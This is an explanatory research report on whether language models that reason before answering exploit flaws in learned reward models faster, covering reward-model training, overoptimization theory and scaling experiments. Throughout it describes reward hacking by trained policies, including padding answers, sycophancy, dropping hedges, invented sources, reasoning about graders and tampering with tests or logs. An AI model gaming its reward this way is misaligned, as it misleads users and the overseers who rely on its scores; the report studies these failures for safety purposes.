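# Whether extended reasoning makes language models better at exploiting learned reward models

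## Reward models, overoptimization and policies that think

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they choose, and further training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model's predictions are imperfect, a language model trained hard enough against them can learn to give bad answers that score well.

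Since late 2024, developers have also trained language models to reason at length in writing before they answer. Some systems combine this with training against reward models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose last training stage mixes problems that a program can check with reward models for general preferences. It therefore matters whether a model that reasons first is better at exploiting the reward model's errors than one that answers at once.

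### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models are trained on judgments about which of two answers to a prompt is better. For InstructGPT, an early language model trained with a reward model, OpenAI asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

To get from pairs to scores, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the subject, derives it in two steps. Each answer has a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b is p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, turns this into

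P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

where x is the prompt. The network that computes r is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for the whole answer.

Suppose the network gives answer a a score of 2.0 and answer b a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers a is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the labeler's actual choice. This loss is 0.20 if the labeler chose a and 1.70 if the labeler chose b, in which case the update pulls the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%. A reward of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and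 comparing two reward models requires putting them on a common scale first.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of new labelers 69.6% of the time. The first group agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so disagreement among people may explain much of the error. But these accuracies apply to answers like those the labelers had already compared. Training against the reward model moves the policy towards different answers, where average accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable the reward model is.

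### How a policy trains against the reward model

The language model in training is the policy, written π: for each prompt x it defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y. It starts as a copy of some earlier model, π₀. The usual objective is to make the following as large as possible, on average over prompts:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected score of the policy's own answers, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers sampled from the policy, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. An answer whose probability has risen from 1% to 8% contributes log 8, about 2.1 nats, each time it is sampled. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.21 points of reward.

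*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early experiment with summaries of Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows that the optimal policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales, so a smaller β magnifies differences in score. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.3 times as likely as the other at β = 0.12 and 12 times as likely at β = 0.04. If that difference in score was an error of the reward model, the policy amplifies it just as it would a real difference in quality.

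Many current recipes omit the penalty. Lambert gives GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models from 2026, as examples, and links the change partly to the spread of rewards computed by programs, where overoptimization is less of a danger.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of several algorithms for optimizing a policy against a reward model. The policy samples a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. GRPO does not need a separate network to estimate the expected reward.

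Best-of-n sampling applies the same optimization pressure without training. The policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

### Overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on. The gold reward is the score that stands for the truth in an experiment, such as a human rating. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the score from a larger reward model. The proxy–gold gap is the difference between the proxy and gold rewards. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. An exploit is a feature of answers that raises the proxy reward without making the answers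 better.

Length is the standard example of overoptimization. Imagine a reward model that adds 0.3 points for every hundred words because labelers tended to pick the longer answer. The policy's answers start at 100 words and leave things out. As they grow to 300 words, they add useful facts, and both the proxy and gold rewards rise. After that, each further hundred words is padding, which raises the proxy reward by 0.3 and lowers the gold reward by, say, 0.2. By 800 words, the gap between the two has widened by 2.5 points, because the proxy reward has risen another 1.5 and the gold reward has fallen by 1.0, a decline that a developer tracking only the proxy would not see.

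Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 9* that an overoptimized policy does improve at the proxy, even on new prompts. The problem is that the proxy does not accurately measure the intended goal.

Real training runs have come close to the imaginary one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model for long-form question answering, and the average answer grew from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. They then grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Within groups, the reward rose by 0.02 points, about 2% of the total gain of 0.82. On two other datasets, length left 27% and 53% of the gain unexplained. Longer answers can be better, and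 simulated judges preferred the trained policy to its starting point 58% of the time, but they also preferred a policy trained on length alone, with no reward model, 56% of the time.

Those reward models are old, and the bias has since changed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a public ranking, on school mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong one. An older model scored the padded answers too highly. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to counter a preference for length, overcorrected and ranked short wrong answers above long correct ones. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they lacked a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". Sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy) also persisted, and resisted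 the simple correction that worked for length.

Some of this comes from the comparisons themselves. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among those annotators chose, and that annotators systematically reward sycophantic ones. More broadly, it argues that reward models rely on several such features at once, so correcting for one can redirect the training pressure to another. A policy could therefore find different exploits from its predecessor even when the old exploit is gone.

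### Policies that think

Given a prompt x, a thinking policy first samples a reasoning trace z from π(z | x), and then an answer y from π(y | x, z). The reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as input, so the reward is r(x, y). In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used this arrangement for everyday requests such as essay outlines and meal plans. They paired every thinking policy with one trained the same way but without the trace, which is the kind of comparison this report's question requires.

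A thinking policy, like any other, gives the reward model a distribution of answers to score. The probability of an answer is the sum, over all traces, of the trace's probability times the probability of the answer given that trace. If thinking makes exploitation easier, it must do so by changing how likely each answer is, or how fast training shifts those probabilities.

Training still changes the trace, although nothing scores it. Algorithms such as GRPO normally assign the advantage of the whole output to every token, including those in the trace, so traces that tend to lead to high-scoring answers become more common, whatever they contain. Training therefore reinforces reasoning about what a reader would like to hear as much as reasoning about the user's problem, if the answers that follow score equally.

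Most training of reasoning models has used a programmed check instead of a learned reward model: a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the submitted code against unit tests. Such a check does not favor length or flattery, and Lambert considers these rewards much less prone to overoptimization. They can still be exploited in other ways. A function that hard-codes the three expected outputs will pass a test with three cases, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check on the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A model can sometimes find a flaw in unit tests by reading the test file, whereas a reward model's biases lie in its weights, and the policy normally encounters them only through the scores on its own answers. Evidence about one kind of cheating therefore applies only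 partly to the other. *DeepSeekMath* used learned reward models for mathematics, with training labels that came from a rule about correct answers, so the distinction between the two kinds of reward does not exactly match the one between mathematics and chat.

Reasoning by the judge is the other related topic. An ordinary reward model reads the answer once and outputs a score, whereas a reasoning judge is a language model that writes an explanation before giving a score or verdict. Either kind of grader can be used with a policy that reasons or one that does not. Letting the judge reason changes how good the proxy is, while letting the policy reason changes what is optimizing against that proxy, so an experiment that does both at once cannot show which change caused the result.

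### Four meanings of "better at exploiting"

Suppose a thinking and a non-thinking policy train against the same reward model. "Better at exploiting" can then mean four things, and the evidence answers them differently:

- The thinking policy needs fewer training steps before an exploit takes over its answers.
- It spends less KL divergence to get there, so that a smaller departure from the starting policy is enough.
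- It has a larger proxy–gold gap at the end of training.
- Its exploits are harder for people to notice.

Training steps are the easiest to count, but the effect of each step depends on the learning rate and batch size. If a policy learns everything faster, its answers will both peak and decline in quality sooner.

KL divergence removes some of that dependence but introduces another problem. For a thinking policy, researchers can measure it over the trace and answer together or over the answer alone. The joint figure is always at least as large as the answer-only figure, because a policy can change how it reasons and still give the same answers. A thinking policy may therefore appear to have changed a lot when its answers have barely changed.

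The final gap between proxy and gold reward depends on when training stops, and a large gap does not by itself mean bad answers. Suppose both policies start at zero on both scales. The thinking policy finishes with a proxy reward of 3.0 and a gold reward of 1.2, and the other policy finishes with 2.0 and 0.8. The thinking policy has the larger gap, 1.8 against 1.2, but it also gives better answers. A developer would prefer it, at least while the gold reward is still rising, whether the result is called more exploitation or more skill.

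These numbers don't measure how noticeable an exploit is. The most heavily optimized policy in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* wrote summaries that nearly all followed one garbled template and ended in phrases like "pls halp", which anyone would notice after reading a few. The problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was harder to notice. Lambert recounts that the update's training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update made the model validate almost anything a user claimed. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It released the update on April 25 and withdrew it three days later.

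## Theoretical reasons for and against a speed-up

Thinking could help a policy exploit a reward model in three ways. The policy could compare several drafts and submit the one most likely to score well. It could plan an unusual answer that it would otherwise almost never produce. Or it could work out what the reward model tends to favor. Each argument depends on assumptions that may be false, and the same abilities could make the answers better instead.

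An imperfect reward model is likely to have exploits whether or not the policy thinks, though thinking can affect how soon and how far the policy exploits it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues about pairs of reward functions. A pair is unhackable if no change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. On a rich enough set of policies, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies the same way, apart from trivial cases such as a reward that never varies. On a finite set of policies, an imperfect proxy can still form an unhackable pair with the true reward. A language model can shift its probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts, so its set of policies is closer to the rich kind.

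### What selecting on a noisy score can do

The simplest account of overoptimization treats the proxy reward as true quality plus noise. Let X be an answer's gold reward and Z the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward s is

E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

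Gao and colleagues prove this formula and call the effect regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better, and the other point is error.

Regressional Goodhart alone cannot make the gold reward fall. However noisy the reward model is, the expected gold reward rises by a positive fraction of any increase in the proxy score, so the gap between them widens but both keep rising. The gold reward did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and they mainly attribute this to answers moving outside the range on which the reward model was trained, where its score tracks quality less well.

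Assuming a different error distribution only partly changes this conclusion. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of quality and light-tailed (extreme values are exponentially rare), the gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with answers no better than the starting policy's. Even then, the gold reward falls back only to its starting level, not below it. The two open reward models they sampled looked mostly light-tailed, so they suspect that real overoptimization comes from dependence between error and quality, where the answers that the reward model overrates most tend to be bad.

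Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that gold reward X and error Z are independent. If both are normal, with Var(X) = a, Var(Z) = b and covariance c, gold reward changes by (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) for each point of proxy reward. They assume that gold reward varies more than error, which keeps this slope positive. If error varies more, the slope can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each additional point of proxy reward lowers gold reward by 0.25 points. In another of their examples, heavy-tailed errors are largest for the worst answers, and selecting for high proxy reward drives gold reward to its minimum.

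More selection is therefore not enough to explain an earlier decline. Thinking would have to lead the policy sooner to answers whose quality is low because of the features the reward model overrates. Even without doing this, thinking could widen the proxy–gold gap. Suppose it makes a policy's answers uniformly good, so that Var(X) falls from 1 to 0.25 while Var(Z) stays at 1. Only a fifth of each further point of proxy reward is then real improvement, because there is less variation in quality to select on.

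### Comparing drafts before answering

Suppose a policy writes 16 drafts in its reasoning trace and submits the one it judges best. Across drafts, X and Z are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The largest of 16 such values is 1.77 on average, and what the policy gains depends on what its judgment tracks:

| Judgment tracks | Gold reward | Error | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
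| Quality (X) | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| The reward model's score (X + Z) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| The reward model's error (Z) | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

When a policy judges drafts by their score, the relevant standard deviation is that of quality plus error, 1.41, so the best draft scores 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50, and half of that is error. A judgment unrelated to quality or error gains nothing. Judging by quality and judging by error produce the same proxy reward, so a developer who watches only that reward cannot tell which one the policy is doing.

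Training against the reward model favors judgments that track its score. A policy that starts out judging drafts by quality can raise its proxy reward from 1.77 to 2.50 by shifting its judgments towards the reward model's preferences, but its gold reward then falls from 1.77 to 1.25. This is consistent with the regressional formula, which covers stricter selection by the same criterion from a fixed pool of answers, because here the criterion changes while the number of drafts stays fixed. Even after the shift, the policy's answers are better on average than those of a policy that writes only one draft, whose expected gold reward is 0.

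There is some evidence that a model's judgment of its own drafts tracks quality. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study "sharpening", which uses a model's own assessment, or self-reward, to select among its answers. One such self-reward is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. Using seven models and six tasks, they sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest self-reward. This often beat greedy decoding, the usual method, which takes the likeliest token at each step. Their explanation is that recognizing a good answer can be easier than producing one. The experiment supports the idea that self-assessment is useful, but because the selection happened outside the model, it doesn't show that policies assess their own drafts in their traces.

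Huang and colleagues stress that sharpening cannot create information that the model lacks. This is the main reason to doubt that comparing drafts helps exploitation. A policy can pick the draft that the reward model will overrate only if it already has information about that reward model's errors. At the start of training it has received no scores, but it may share some of the errors, since reward models are usually built from language models and two models from the same family may both overrate confident prose. The overlap is probably smallest on tasks where the policy can check its work, such as sums, and larger on essays. As training continues, the scores supply the missing information, but a policy that answers immediately receives it too.

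### Planning and rare exploits

Training can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. Some exploits need several coordinated features, such as a plausible but invented source for every claim in a long answer. Suppose a policy that answers immediately produces this exploit once in 10,000 answers, and one that outlines its answer first produces it once in 1,000. If each training step samples 1,024 answers, the policy that answers immediately has a 10% chance per step of sampling the exploit at least once, and the policy that outlines first has a 64% chance.

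A higher starting rate also makes the exploit cheaper in KL divergence. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the least divergence needed to raise the probability of an event from α to η:

η log(η/α) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − α))

The paper applies this to correct mathematical solutions, but it holds for any event, including an exploit. Raising the share of answers that use the exploit to half requires at least 3.9 nats if it starts at 1 in 10,000, and at least 2.8 nats if it starts at 1 in 1,000.

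Kwa and colleagues found an extreme case when they searched for token strings that one of the reward models would score highly. The best string was so improbable that a language model using it for 1% of its answers would move 13.35 nats from its starting point and gain only about 0.03 points of reward. Planning in ordinary language would hardly make such a string more likely. Such planning should help most with exploits that a sensible plan can describe.

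The argument assumes that an exploit with a higher starting rate takes over sooner, and the evidence for this is mixed. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers used a loophole. A policy that cheated more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one that rarely cheated. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem, and it varied between runs with identical settings. Sampling more answers led to earlier onset, which fits the idea that rare exploits are delayed because they must first be sampled. These rewards came from automatic checks on code, so the timings may not carry over to learned reward models.

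In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on a learned judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained a planted feature. Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, but in two of the eight combinations of dataset and feature it never began. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in those two for the policy to find.

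On the instruction-following dataset, a preference for certain words took hold at step 116, one for a particular format at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478. Features that accompanied good answers more often in the first 60 steps took hold earlier. The odds of finding the favored words were slightly higher in successful answers than in failed ones, while the odds of finding self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in failed ones. A feature that accompanies good answers becomes more common as those answers do, before the policy learns to favor the feature itself.

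The format also spread more slowly after its discovery. When explicitly asked for it, the untrained model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. Planning could plausibly help with an exploit that is hard to carry out, like this one. It is less clear why planning would make a feature accompany good answers more often.

Planning may also improve ordinary answers enough to keep the policy from learning the exploit, since GRPO favors only answers that beat their group's average. Suppose ordinary answers score about 1.0 and an exploit scores 2.2. If planning raises ordinary answers to 2.0, the exploit's lead shrinks from 1.2 to 0.2, which is small enough to disappear in the normal variation between answers.

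### Working out what the reward model likes

The case for a speed-up is strongest if the policy can reason about the reward model itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, argues that more capable policies search harder and so end up in the evaluator's blind spots, where a high score is easier to achieve than real quality. In the progression it describes, policies first exaggerate surface features such as length, then fabricate reasoning, then deliberately manipulate the evaluator's biases, and finally tamper with tests or logs. The survey presents this as a hypothesis that organizes known cases, and it does not separate the effect of thinking from the effects of capability and optimization pressure.

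Gao and colleagues classed such behavior as adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their own models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. Policies that use extended reasoning are obvious candidates, and some write about their graders in their reasoning traces.

Reasoning about the reward model helps the policy exploit it only if the reasoning produces a guess about what the reward model favors, the guess is right, and the answer follows from it. The second condition is the doubtful one, because while writing, the policy can draw only on general knowledge of what people and graders like and on whatever earlier updates have built into its weights.

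General knowledge about graders may mislead a policy. One that reasoned "graders like thorough answers" and wrote longer answers would lose points with the reward models that Fein and colleagues found to have overcorrected for length. It would do better to guess that graders like confidence and praise, which ordinary experience of people also suggests.

Training can also correct a wrong guess. If the policy assumes in some traces that the reader wants detail and in others that the reader wants reassurance, the traces that lead to higher scores become more common. The policy can apply a rule stated in words to essays, recipes and medical questions alike, so the rule could spread across prompts faster than a habit learned separately for each. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect thinking to speed up exploitation. But a policy that answers without thinking can also generalize,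 since an update that makes it more flattering on one prompt usually affects its answers to others. Whether a written rule spreads faster than an unwritten one is an empirical question.

The rule may also be a good one. Reasoning about what the reader would want involves modelling the user as much as the grader. Where the reward model is accurate, it rewards what the user wants, so this reasoning improves the answer.

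### Why equal KL divergence is not a fair comparison

One way to compare thinking and non-thinking policies is to measure the gold reward of each at the same KL divergence from its starting point. A thinking policy's traces also contribute to its divergence, so measuring it over traces and answers together can overstate how far the answers have moved.

Write KL(z, y) for the divergence between the trained and starting policies over traces and answers together, and KL(y) for the divergence over answers alone. The joint probability π(z, y | x) equals π(y | x) · π(z | x, y), and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

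KL(z, y) = KL(y) + E[KL(π(z | x, y) ‖ π₀(z | x, y))]

The last term compares the traces that lead to a given answer before and after training, averaged over the trained policy's answers. A KL divergence is never negative, so KL(y) is at most KL(z, y). This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, by which putting two distributions through the same process (here, deleting the trace) cannot increase the divergence between them. *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) states the general result, and *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) applies this kind of decomposition to reasoning traces and answers.

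The joint divergence over traces and answers can be much larger than the divergence over answers alone. For example, a policy might open its trace with "Let me think" or "First" with equal probability, and the choice might have no effect on the answer. If training raises the probability of one opening to 99%, the joint divergence rises by 0.64 nats while the distribution of answers stays the same. Twenty independent choices shifted the same way add nearly 13 nats.

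If measured divergence includes the reasoning trace, a thinking policy may have changed its answers less than a non-thinking policy at the same divergence, and may look safer for that reason alone. A KL penalty with the same β causes a similar problem because it also penalizes changes to the thinking policy's trace, which may slow both its improvement and its exploitation of the reward model.

Measuring the divergence of the answers alone would help, but this is hard because it requires summing over every possible trace, and a handful of samples gives a poor estimate. The starting points may also differ. A policy that already picks the best of 16 drafts before training starts with a divergence of zero by definition, even though its answers can be up to 1.8 nats from those of a policy that submits its only draft.

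Gao and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach the same result, and they concluded that KL should not be used to compare different optimization methods. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior greatly. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted the results against proxy reward. Comparing the gold rewards of a thinking and a non-thinking policy at equal proxy reward avoids the problem with traces, though it does not show which policy reached that proxy reward sooner.

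### Where an advantage would have to come from

The reward model never sees the trace, and this limits what thinking can contribute. With a KL penalty on traces and answers together, the optimal policy gives each pair a probability proportional to

π₀(z, y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The exponential does not depend on z, so summing over all traces gives an answer probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

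If a policy that thinks and one that doesn't start with the same distribution of answers and both reach their optimum, they end with the same distribution too, including any exploits. Any advantage from thinking must therefore come from a different starting distribution or from easier learning, where training gets closer to the optimum or takes fewer steps to reach it. Comparing drafts and planning can change the starting distribution. Working out the reward model's preferences could also change it if the policy guesses them well before training begins. Otherwise, working them out can help only by making learning easier.

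The argument assumes that both networks can represent the optimum, which is not always true. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task in which a model must follow a chain of links to its end. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed-depth transformer (the usual architecture of language models) can solve this task at every length in a single step. A one-layer transformer can solve it by writing out intermediate steps. An exploit that requires a long computation could therefore be available only to a thinking policy.

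*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) examines the learning side with a thought Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in some state takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. Hanna and Corrado add a thought state and thought actions. A thought action earns no reward and changes only the thought state, but the agent's next action can depend on that state.

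In this model the optimal policy never thinks, because each thought takes a step and each step discounts future rewards by a factor γ. Three thoughts before acting multiply the value of what follows by γ³, or 0.73 when γ is 0.9. (Without discounting, thinking doesn't lower the return, so an optimal policy may also think.) Thinking helps only while the policy is still imperfect. Hanna and Corrado prove that a step of policy improvement replaces an ordinary action with a thought only if the policy would do better from the new thought state than from the old one. The starting policy must therefore already contain better behavior that the thought can trigger.

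They also give a condition under which thinking makes a rare goal easier to find. Let p₀ be a lower bound on the chance of reaching the goal without the thought, p₁ a lower bound on the chance after it, and p_c a lower bound on the chance of having the thought. Thinking lowers their bound on the difficulty of learning if p_c · p₁ > p₀. Suppose the goal is a high-scoring exploit. If a direct answer hits it once in 10,000 attempts, a certain line of thought leads to it once in 500, and the policy follows that line a fifth of the time, the product is 1 in 2,500, four times the direct rate. If the policy follows that line only once in 100 attempts, the product is 1 in 50,000 and thinking does not help. The same condition applies when the goal is a correct answer.

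Hanna and Corrado tested this on a grid where an agent had to visit one corner and then the opposite one. Pretraining had taught some agents to go to either corner on a cue. Pretrained agents that could give themselves the cue as a thought learned the new task much faster than those that could not. The pretrained agents that could not think still began to learn, because a few moves in one direction served as a cue. Agents without pretraining learned nothing, whether or not they could think.

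Their test on language models calls for more caution. Eleven models added five four-digit numbers, with and without intermediate steps in the prompt. The steps raised every model's accuracy, in one case from 5% to 96%, but they included the correct partial sums, so only the last addition was left to do. The test shows that a good thought state helps, but it provides little evidence of how often a model reaches one unaided.

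An earlier paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023), describes written reasoning as a way to improve a policy, like the tree search in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Search finds a better move than the network's first choice, and the network then learns to make that move directly. Zhang and Parkes similarly had a model work out sums step by step, trained it on the results without the steps, and then moved on to longer numbers. Starting from examples with at most six digits, the model taught itself to add numbers of up to 29 digits with at least 98% accuracy.

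A policy that answers directly can thus learn what reasoning discovers, so a thinking policy's advantage may be that it learns faster. Whether that is good or bad depends on what the reasoning improves. Addition has a reliable procedure, so the reasoned answers were usually better than the direct ones. But small mistakes compounded from round to round unless the model answered several versions of each problem and discarded inconsistent answers. With a flawed reward model in place of a reliable procedure, the same loop could teach the policy to use an exploit without reasoning after first finding it through reasoning.

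Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that rewarding only the final answer teaches their simple transformer to follow the chain step by step if the training data contain enough easy examples. If every example requires a long chain, the policy barely changes even after exponentially long training. In a related experiment, a 3-billion-parameter language model reached 96% accuracy on hard arithmetic problems after training on a mix of difficulties, compared with 53% after training on the hard problems alone.

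If exploits follow the same pattern, a thinking policy will learn an elaborate exploit only when simpler versions of it already earn higher reward. Padding, flattery and removing hedges raise the reward immediately and need no chain of reasoning, so thinking helps least with the exploits that researchers know best.

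## Reward-model scaling experiments and what they imply for stronger policies

The early experiments on overoptimization did not use thinking policies, but some trained policies of different sizes against the same reward model. These are the closest older evidence, because a larger policy, like a thinking one, gives better answers from the start. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made almost no difference to overoptimization. Other researchers have since found that more capable policies exploit their rewards sooner in some cases and later or less in others, depending on the reward and on how they measured exploitation.

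### A reward model in place of people

Human ratings are too expensive for tracing a full overoptimization curve, because each point requires many ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold standard. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty or by best-of-n, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. Liu and colleagues later reused this design to study reasoning judges.

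*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy reward model scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the top-scoring one was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Gold rewards follow a clean trend only when averaged over many prompts, and the gold model also makes mistakes, so a policy that exploited an error shared by both models would appear to be improving.

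### Where the gold reward peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, followed two curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes the initial gain and β how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the height of the peak.) With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. By d = 4, or 16 nats, it has fallen back to its starting value.

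The formula for best-of-n divergence converts these nats into numbers of answers. Choosing the best of n answers multiplies an answer's probability by nFⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of the starting policy's answers that score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. Log F averages −1/n over those answers, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The hypothetical peak at 4 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

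Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and α and β are fitted coefficients. The peak is very sensitive to β. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from a KL divergence of 7 nats to 20. In their runs, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so policies could be optimized further against a larger reward model before the gold reward declined.

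A single peak is probably not unique to these experiments. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under some regularity conditions, the true reward for selection methods with a single strength parameter changes direction at most once as that parameter increases. If thinking made a policy better at exploiting a given reward model, the turning point should therefore come at a smaller d, or the proxy–gold gap should be wider at the same d.

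### The 6B policy peaked where the 1.2B policy did

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of policy size by optimizing policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. They repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Both policies reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

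Gao et al. had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. Its gold reward could have peaked at a smaller divergence, as it does with a smaller reward model, or the policy could have made better use of each training step. They saw neither, and the 6B policy had moved less far from its starting point after the same number of steps. They conclude that larger policies do not apply more optimization power to the reward model or learn faster.

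Their tentative explanation treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The starting policies were trained to imitate human demonstrations. If extra parameters only make that imitation more accurate, a larger policy has a better prior, but the reward model updates it in the same way.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites this result to justify using a single 410-million-parameter policy in all its experiments.

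### From a larger policy to one that thinks longer

Some of these findings also apply to thinking policies. A thinking policy that starts with better answers has less to gain from the same reward model, so a small improvement in its gold reward is not in itself a sign of exploitation. The best-of-n test carries over particularly well because its KL divergence is the same whether or not the traces are counted. Selection changes an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, and leaves the mix of traces behind each answer unchanged. In a trained policy, traces can inflate the KL divergence. Researchers could sample thousands of answers from a model with thinking on and thousands with it off, select with the same reward model, and compare the two peaks in gold reward.

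The explanation based on imitation applies less well to current thinking policies. Many of them have already been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so their starting distribution is no longer just a better model of human demonstrators.

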